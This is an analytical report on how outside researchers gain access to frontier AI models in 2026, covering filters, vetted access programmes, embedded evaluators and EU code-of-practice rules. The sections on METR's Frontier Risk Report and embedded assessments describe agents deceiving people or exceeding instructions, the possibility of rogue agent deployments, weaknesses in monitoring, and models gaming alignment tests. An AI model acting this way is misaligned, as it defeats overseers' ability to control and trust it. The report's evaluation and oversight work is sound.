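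Not everyone ran into the filters. *Model access for third-parties* reports seeing no safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work. Mowshowitz used Fable to improve a draft and triggered a classifier only when he asked it about its own system card. Lambert, one of the harshest critics, found after the change that he could easily enough test whether Fable was restricted on his own work.

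A lack of complaints is weak evidence, though, because some affected groups may choose not to speak. Commenters disagreed about whether an evaluator should reveal what special access it has. Publicity could attract hackers who want the evaluator's API keys. It could also lead other organisations to ask the company for the same access, which might make the company less willing to grant any. One commenter strongly rejected the second argument, arguing that a company can easily ignore such requests and that evaluators who stay quiet about a restriction make it harder to get it removed.

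In AI research, the second side has the better case. An evaluator can disclose that a filter limits its tests without revealing anything about its keys or contracts. Readers need that information to interpret the results, and other researchers need it to judge whether their own problems are unusual.

Together, the accounts show that the restriction affected at least some safety organisations, most seriously those that wanted to measure Fable's skill at AI research.

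### Later Fable models and other companies

The restriction probably still applies, but Anthropic has become less explicit about it. The summary of its 1 September system card for Fable 5.1 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas, and the introduction describes how Mythos 5.1 relaxes safeguards for vetted users in the same two fields. Neither passage mentions AI development.

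Anthropic's developer guide describes a filter that enforces the ban on competing models. This is the best evidence that the safeguard remained in place after Fable 5. The guide does not make clear whether the filter on Fable 5.2 is as broad as the original, or how often it triggers.

Anthropic told *Fortune* that a ban on building competing AI systems is standard across the industry, but a contractual ban is different from a classifier that enforces it during a conversation. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra's filters covers biology and cybersecurity but not AI development, so there is no sign of a similar classifier on that model. It is unclear whether Google has one. In June, Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after Anthropic had made them visible.

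Mowshowitz correctly objects that every AI company invisibly limits some of its models' answers through training, for instance to keep them from writing sexual or violent material. But a trained limit is the same for everybody, and researchers can map it by testing. Anthropic's original safeguard would have switched on for particular requests, so two researchers could have used what looked like the same model and received different levels of help without either knowing.

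## Access programmes for vetted outsiders

A company can weaken its filters for people it has vetted without weakening them for everyone. Anthropic was already doing this manually in 2025, when it exempted some customers from its classifiers after reviewing their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both ran formal programmes. Most are for people who defend computer systems or work in biology, and AI safety researchers don't fit them well.

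### Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology programmes

Anthropic began on 7 April 2026 by giving eleven invited partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell generally, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and the company set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, bringing the total to around 200. Anthropic named "safety testers" among the groups it wanted to admit next, but it's unclear whether that meant people who test AI models.

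A separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser filters on Opus and Sonnet models. In October Anthropic merged the two into a single three-tier programme that also covers Mythos. The table is based on Pogorelec's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Teams that protect their own organisation's systems, small security firms, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration tests and simulated attacks |
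| Red Team Access | Internal and government red teams, security testing firms | Penetration tests and simulated attacks, on systems they have permission to test | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, and existing Glasswing members | Tests of those high-risk systems | Less than in the other tiers |

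Defense Access still blocks most attack-like work. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 five times on each of the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The public filters stopped all 50 runs at the first prompt. The Defense Access filters stopped 46 runs at some point, and the other four, or 8%, succeeded. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on the same benchmark, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

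Anthropic intends this difference, since most defenders don't need to stage attacks. But an evaluator who joined at this tier to measure how well Opus 5.5 can hack would get a figure about an eighth of the real one.

An organisation applies once, and Anthropic places it at the highest tier it qualifies for. The company aims to reply within seven business days, though a Red Team review may take a few weeks. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, and the company can later narrow or withdraw access, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

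Biologists have a separate programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters and all other safeguards still on. Fable 5's filters became much more precise in August, but the model still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic conceded that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research. By early September Anthropic had enrolled the programme's first participants in partnership with the US government, and by late November life scientists could apply. Anthropic has given numbers for Glasswing, but it is unclear how many people it has admitted to either verification programme.

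These two programmes are now the only way to use Mythos 5.2 directly. Price is no longer much of an obstacle. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens once a partner's credits ran out, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $40, the same price as the public Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme also loosens restrictions for people who verify their identity and do defensive work. Members must still follow the company's usage policies and may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised testing.

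OpenAI not only adjusts filters for members but also makes special models for them. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and in August 2026 it added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many defenders had been running into high refusal rates on frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also split Daybreak, a related programme, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and code review, while Daybreak Red also allows offensive tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

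eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that, on one set of test requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, and Sol with Daybreak Blue access 2%. Press accounts disagree about whether Daybreak Blue removes Sol's system-level filters or leaves some on. If it removes them, nearly all of the remaining refusals must come from Sol's training, and a filter exemption can't lift those.

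A specially trained model is more useful for security work than for studying Sol, because a result from GPT-5.6-Cyber may not hold for the model the public uses.

OpenAI has continued the series, since Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2 includes a GPT-6 Cyber. It is unclear how many people OpenAI has admitted. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

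### What safety researchers can apply for

Researchers outside these two fields can sometimes get cheaper access, but their requests go through the usual filters. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year and extended the company's free credits from mostly biological research to other sciences, which might include AI safety. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to cybersecurity teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That would cover about 17 people for a working year if each used as much as the median OpenAI researcher did in October.

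Credits help with cost, but there is no sign that either offer changes what the models will answer. Even members of the cybersecurity programmes must follow the usage policies, so a researcher who has only credits is unlikely to be exempt.

Early access usually depends on a direct arrangement with the company. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test its abilities and safeguards. METR negotiated access to the safeguard-free Sol in a similar way. An academic without contacts at the company has no formal way to apply.

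In mid-2026, a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* knew of no programme that lifted the safeguards on AI development work, and there still seems to be none. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* named cybersecurity and life sciences as the two routes to looser filters when Mythos 5.1 launched in September, and Mythos 5.2 has the same two. Anthropic may have granted private exemptions, but the public programme for academics that Lambert asked for in June has not appeared.

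Some safety researchers could apply for cybersecurity access. Suppose a professor studies whether AI agents steal passwords when a task gives them an incentive to. The cybersecurity filters may well block this work. The university's security team would qualify for Defense Access, but the professor isn't protecting any particular system, and an organisation whose main business is not defence may be ineligible. An individual applicant needs a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which someone who studies language models may not have. Even if Anthropic approved the professor, the filters would still block simulated attacks, which the experiment might resemble.

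### Release by government approval

For part of June 2026, the US government decided who could use the newest models. President Trump had signed an executive order that month that set up a framework for federal agencies to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Taking part was voluntary and the framework was unfinished, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

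On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. It would even have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, so some insiders faced the same ban as outsiders.

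The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable's safeguards. Officials also reportedly worried that a group with ties to China was able to use Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Fable research and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. If Stamos was right, the ban kept Fable from honest users but did little to hinder attackers. The concern about Mythos rests on unconfirmed reports, but if they are true, it would be harder to dismiss because that model has fewer filters.

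The government partly reversed itself on 26 June and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline for everyone. It was the same model with more safeguards, but anyone could buy it, whereas the government had a list of Mythos customers it trusted.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI called the restriction a temporary step and objected to making it the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that political appointees were choosing who got the model, company by company, without a law or a process. METR had already evaluated Sol and published its findings that day, although almost nobody could buy the model.

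The government lifted its controls on 30 June and Fable returned worldwide. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, and its relationship with the government became calmer, perhaps in return. US officials still help choose users by reviewing new applicants for Specialized Access with Anthropic.

### Researchers outside the United States

The June ban itself did foreign researchers little harm, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and came back after 18. But they learned that a model could disappear overnight, mid-experiment, because of a decision by a government they don't vote for. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the US. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a foreign doctoral student in California would have lost Fable while an American supervisor kept it.

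Mythos stayed harder to access for longer. Poireault reported that Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners after US organisations had regained theirs. In early September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, even though Anthropic had expanded Glasswing to more than fifteen countries three months earlier. Foreign governments sometimes had better access. UK AISI, for example, was running hacking tests on Mythos 5 in late July.

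By October Anthropic was working with the US government to make more organisations abroad eligible for the highest tier. Anthropic also considers applicants' legal environment and the risk that someone could force them to hand over access. It could therefore reject a researcher because of the country they work in, however good their record is.

### What identity checks can settle

A company can use an identity check to find out who is making a request, which a classifier usually can't determine from the request. When Anthropic checks an individual, an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds their identity document and a selfie. Organisations also describe their security work and confirm that they have the required security controls. Anthropic already adjusts its filters by field for members it has checked, so it could probably do the same for AI research.

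A company that checks an applicant's identity can't be sure who will use the account later. Even METR, a careful organisation, had an API key stolen in March. To reduce this risk, Anthropic makes API keys for Defense Access expire every seven days, and members have until 15 December to replace them with a login method that resists phishing. A security company can meet these requirements more easily than an academic who runs experiments alone.

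Even verified users can misuse a model, so Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default and monitors them. Its cybersecurity programme also normally requires human review of automated flags. This is awkward for an evaluator with unpublished findings about Anthropic, because the company's staff could read them. Anthropic is developing a system that stores the data on the customer's infrastructure and by default leaves any human review to the customer, but the system was not yet available as of late November.

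Anthropic also gives some people a model's results without access to the model itself. Customers of its Claude Security product can have Mythos scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't write prompts for it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. It works well for defenders, who want the fixes, but it is useless to safety researchers who want to study Mythos, because they need to choose the prompts and see the replies.

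Companies also have a commercial interest in whom they choose to trust. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. A bank or software company can offer revenue and publicity in return for access, while a small safety group can offer criticism, which is valuable but may be unwelcome. Published rules and reply times make favouritism less likely at the lower tiers, though Anthropic still weighs several factors and makes the decision itself.

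Members then depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic's right to withdraw access is reasonable if someone misuses it, but a researcher with a year of work at stake might soften an embarrassing finding to avoid losing access. There's no evidence that this has happened in these programmes, though it would be hard to detect. Having an independent body do the vetting would weaken the link between a researcher's conclusions and their access. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that such a body might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects, but decisions about access remain with Anthropic and, at the top tier, the US government.

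People without an institution have the fewest options. Anthropic lets them apply only for Defense Access, and only on a paid plan. The requirement for a record of reported vulnerabilities makes sense in cybersecurity, where such records are common and easy to check. AI safety has no equivalent, and some of its researchers work alone or have just entered the field. A programme for them would need other evidence of good faith, such as a reference from an established researcher or how they use a small initial grant of access, which could then grow.

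## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Members of the cybersecurity and biology programmes still work from outside the companies, sending requests to a model with looser filters and reading its replies. In 2026, a few evaluators also got to see companies' unreleased models and internal records, and some of them worked on the companies' premises.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. By then, the company's staff may have been using the model for a long time, and it could already have done damage, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every agent and how staff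 respond to alerts. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Apollo was working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it had a stake in this conclusion. But its main example, the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, supports the argument because it happened much earlier in development than the stage outsiders normally see.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR assessed each company's internal use of AI as a whole, so it can repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a new model to be released.

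METR tested both the models shared with it and public models. Measuring how far internal models are ahead requires access to both, but ordinary outsiders have only the public ones. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence on capabilities included six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

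METR also collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. Some came from system cards and METR's own tests, and the companies reported others privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

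METR's main conclusion was about "rogue deployments", sets of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR credits this result to the depth of its access, which let it leave out caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

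METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. A week before publication, it sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. Unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the text.

They had other ways to influence it, though. A company could leave at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information, and METR would not have told anyone. Readers know that four companies took part, but not whether a fifth withdrew because it disliked its private report. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, a report on those that stay will make the industry look safer than it is.

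Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and the report doesn't mark where those details were removed.

METR is unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety.

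It is reasonable to leave out a claim that is hard to defend, whether or not it would offend anyone. The lack of comparisons matters more, because a government or customer may well want to know which company monitors its agents best. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary exercise, because if a company pulls out, it loses some credibility but METR loses its evidence.

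### METR's staff inside Anthropic

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and now lists a second one, from August to October. This is probably its assessment of Anthropic alone, which has the same dates.

METR's *Updates* records that a METR employee had previously spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. METR published the results in March. An Anthropic employee had started that collaboration separately from the *Frontier Risk Report*. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found weaknesses in the companies' monitoring.

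In the larger visit that began on 12 August, METR instead studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on the small news site Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company until 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

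On 15 October, while this work was under way, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

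METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and depends on how METR analysed the data. Other analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was substantially uncertain about this too.

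Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items.

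Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor would find it useful to know how much Anthropic's algorithms have improved and what is holding them back. But according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who won't see the evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

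A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had made a broader argument against this kind of secrecy. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is at too early a stage for evaluators simply to "verify" or "audit" companies' claims. Evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, whereas an accountant auditing a company's books can rely on settled rules for what they should contain. A model may also do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests. Cotra thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

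### What METR could see in the private report

Even with the redactions, METR could tell the public about uncertainty that Anthropic had left out of its public Risk Report. In that report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, and according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

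METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two.

Anthropic uses an acceleration threshold as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have made a strong case for the second conclusion.

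An evaluator who has only the document can do less. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed a different section of the same report, on misalignment, based solely on Anthropic's internal version. They describe their review as relatively lightweight.

Anthropic still controlled what METR could investigate. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result might have helped settle how well Anthropic supplies its safety researchers with computing power, which outsiders can't determine from the company's published figures.

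Working closely with a company also creates personal conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague with no such conflict. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar commitment to stronger outside assessment. Details of the Hugging Face attack had recently alarmed the AI field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

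The programme that followed is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (which does interpretability research) and Transluce (a non-profit that studies AI behaviour). They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The programme's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees.

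Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, or the controls on either. They will look at whether training gives models an incentive to do this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

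Transluce has a smaller task and six weeks to do it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will assess how well the tests OpenAI runs after training detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. An outside review is useful because a company might otherwise rely for years on a test that misses the behaviour it is meant to catch.

Assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It has used that right to disclose that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

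Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that these conversations matter because they reveal what an evaluator has missed. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could see what staff tell one another.

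OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. If they learn something informally, they can use a process to get a statement about it from the company.

These limits probably won't hinder Transluce much, because it can judge a test by examining it and its results and talking to a few of the people who built it. They could be a bigger problem for Apollo, because any team at OpenAI might notice an agent trying to get round its controls. An employee who wants to report this to Apollo would know that the company will be involved before the conversation really starts. Some employees would still speak up, but they would have more reason to stay quiet the more embarrassing their information was.

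Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His view is hardly neutral, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he knows what such work requires.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for choosing credible partners and valuable questions when nobody had forced it to, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly true, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

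### What visitors can do, and what stays closed

The table compares what an ordinary customer can learn with what evaluators can learn under these arrangements. No single team has had everything in the right-hand column.

| Question | API customer | Evaluator inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| What can the best model do? | Can test only the public model | Can test unreleased models |
| Does training reward bad behaviour? | Has to infer it from the finished model | Can examine the training process |
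| How do agents behave in real use? | Sees only their own use | Can learn about incidents across the company |
| Would the company notice a misbehaving agent? | Cannot test this | Can test the monitoring, with permission |
| Is AI speeding up the company's research? | Has public benchmark scores | Can see data on staff, computing power and AI use |

Most of these questions are about the company, so removing the filters from the public model wouldn't answer them. METR could not have learned from its safeguard-free version of GPT-5.6 Sol whether OpenAI's staff would notice a misbehaving agent. The evaluators can also ask insiders what they have access to, rather than guess.

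However, the companies offer very few places to outside evaluators and negotiate with organisations they already know, so a doctoral student or a new research group can't simply apply. Places may remain scarce because every visitor takes up staff time and could leak secrets.

Outside evaluators also can't share much of what they learn with other researchers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that its researchers discuss non-public models only by codename, and even the company's name can be secret. If a METR employee sees an internal result that would save an academic six months of work, the academic will probably have to do that work anyway.

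An AI company's employees can read about a strange failure and start an experiment on it with the same model that day. Outside evaluators get access for a narrower purpose. Apollo can investigate whether OpenAI's models subvert their controls, but its agreement has "scoped rules of access", so its staff can't assume that they may also use those models to write code for an unrelated project. Permission to evaluate a strong model is therefore of little help to researchers who need one to do work for them.

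METR uses free tokens from AI companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The tokens help it keep up with insiders, but they also make it somewhat dependent on the companies it assesses. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on a company financially or operationally. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably pay for tokens with donations, but donors couldn't give it access to unreleased models.

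## The European requirement to give evaluators models with few safeguards

The evaluators who worked inside AI companies in 2026 did so at the companies' invitation. In the European Union, companies have promised some of the same access in advance, including access to helpful-only models, by signing a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

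The part that deals with access is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025. It applies only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. It therefore covers American companies that sell such models there. The law presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter, but they also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

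### Who can claim access

Before a company puts one of these models on the market, it has to assess at least four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Evaluators must get adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its chain of thought, activations, gradients and logits, and the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Evaluators should also get engineering help to find and fix refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

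These rules apply first to the company's own evaluation team. The company must normally also appoint independent outside evaluators and give them the same access, information and time. An evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the company for money, operations or management, and the company doesn't control its conclusions. A fee for one evaluation probably doesn't make an evaluator dependent, but a firm that earned most of its income from OpenAI might not qualify to test OpenAI's models.

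After release, a separate provision requires the company to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought. The company must also publish the criteria it uses to assess applications. The definition of an independent evaluator includes individuals, so an academic could apply.

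| Who | When | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluation team | Before release | Version with the fewest safeguards, reasoning and internals, as appropriate |
| Independent evaluators it appoints | Before release | The same |
| Independent evaluators whose applications it accepts | After release | Best version on sale, version with the fewest safeguards, reasoning |
| Other researchers | At any time | No specific access |

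Researchers with no ties to a company can therefore apply for access but have no right to it. The company decides how many people to admit and may set stricter criteria for the helpful-only version than for the production model. The list of what evaluators receive after release also leaves out activations and logits, so the access is less useful to an interpretability researcher than to someone who measures dangerous capabilities. The chapter mentions support for academic research only as one example of how a company might monitor its model.

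### How much room companies have

When a company decides how much access is adequate, it must consider the risk to the model's security and take suitable precautions. For example, it could require evaluators to use a helpful-only model on its premises. It may also have to run background checks on contractors who could read or change the weights of an unreleased model. None of this clearly allows a company to refuse all deeper access, but words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave the company to make the first judgement about how much to give.

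A company can skip outside evaluation both before and after release if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences, and must not create a materially different risk. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, though a small update might.

A company can also release a model without outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test frontier models, so this exception could matter in practice.

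The words "if it exists" create another limit, because a company that has no helpful-only version doesn't have to train one. Evaluators are also entitled to reduced safeguards only for the risk they are studying, so someone testing a model's biology skills could get a version that still has its cybersecurity filters.

How this applies to Claude Fable's filter on AI development is less clear. The chapter treats a model's ability to create or improve AI systems on its own as a possible source of loss of control, so an evaluator who measures that ability has a good argument for getting a version without the filter. But the provision covers only "safety mitigations", and a company could reply that a filter against competitors isn't one. That argument would be harder for Anthropic to make, because it gave safety as its main reason for the filter.

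The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. Anthropic has signed the code, but METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten. This suggests that the code hasn't yet made 20 days the norm. It doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and include time to design tests and analyse results.

For evaluations before release, a company may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's prompts and results without the evaluator's express permission. The company would therefore need that permission to monitor the tests for agents that reach real systems, as some agents did in the summer of 2026.

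### What the Commission can enforce

Following the code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it. A company that doesn't follow the code or a recognised European standard has to show the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it complies by other adequate means. A signatory that ignored the access provisions would therefore lose its easiest way to show that it complies.

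The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the access provisions. Meta had not signed as of May 2026, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Meta still gave METR access to its internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report*, so a company can refuse to sign and yet offer more access than the code requires.

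The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies to a company that refuses the Commission access to a model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

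The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. It is unclear whether the Office has demanded access to a model yet. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit.

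The Commission can claim much deeper access than the code gives outside evaluators. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. It can have every level of access that the company's own employees have, and it can make the company switch off logs that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. The Commission chooses these evaluators, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI promised "employee-like access" to evaluators that the companies choose themselves.

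It can appoint independent experts for this, partly through open calls for applicants. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but it may count against some of the people with the most experience of testing unreleased models.

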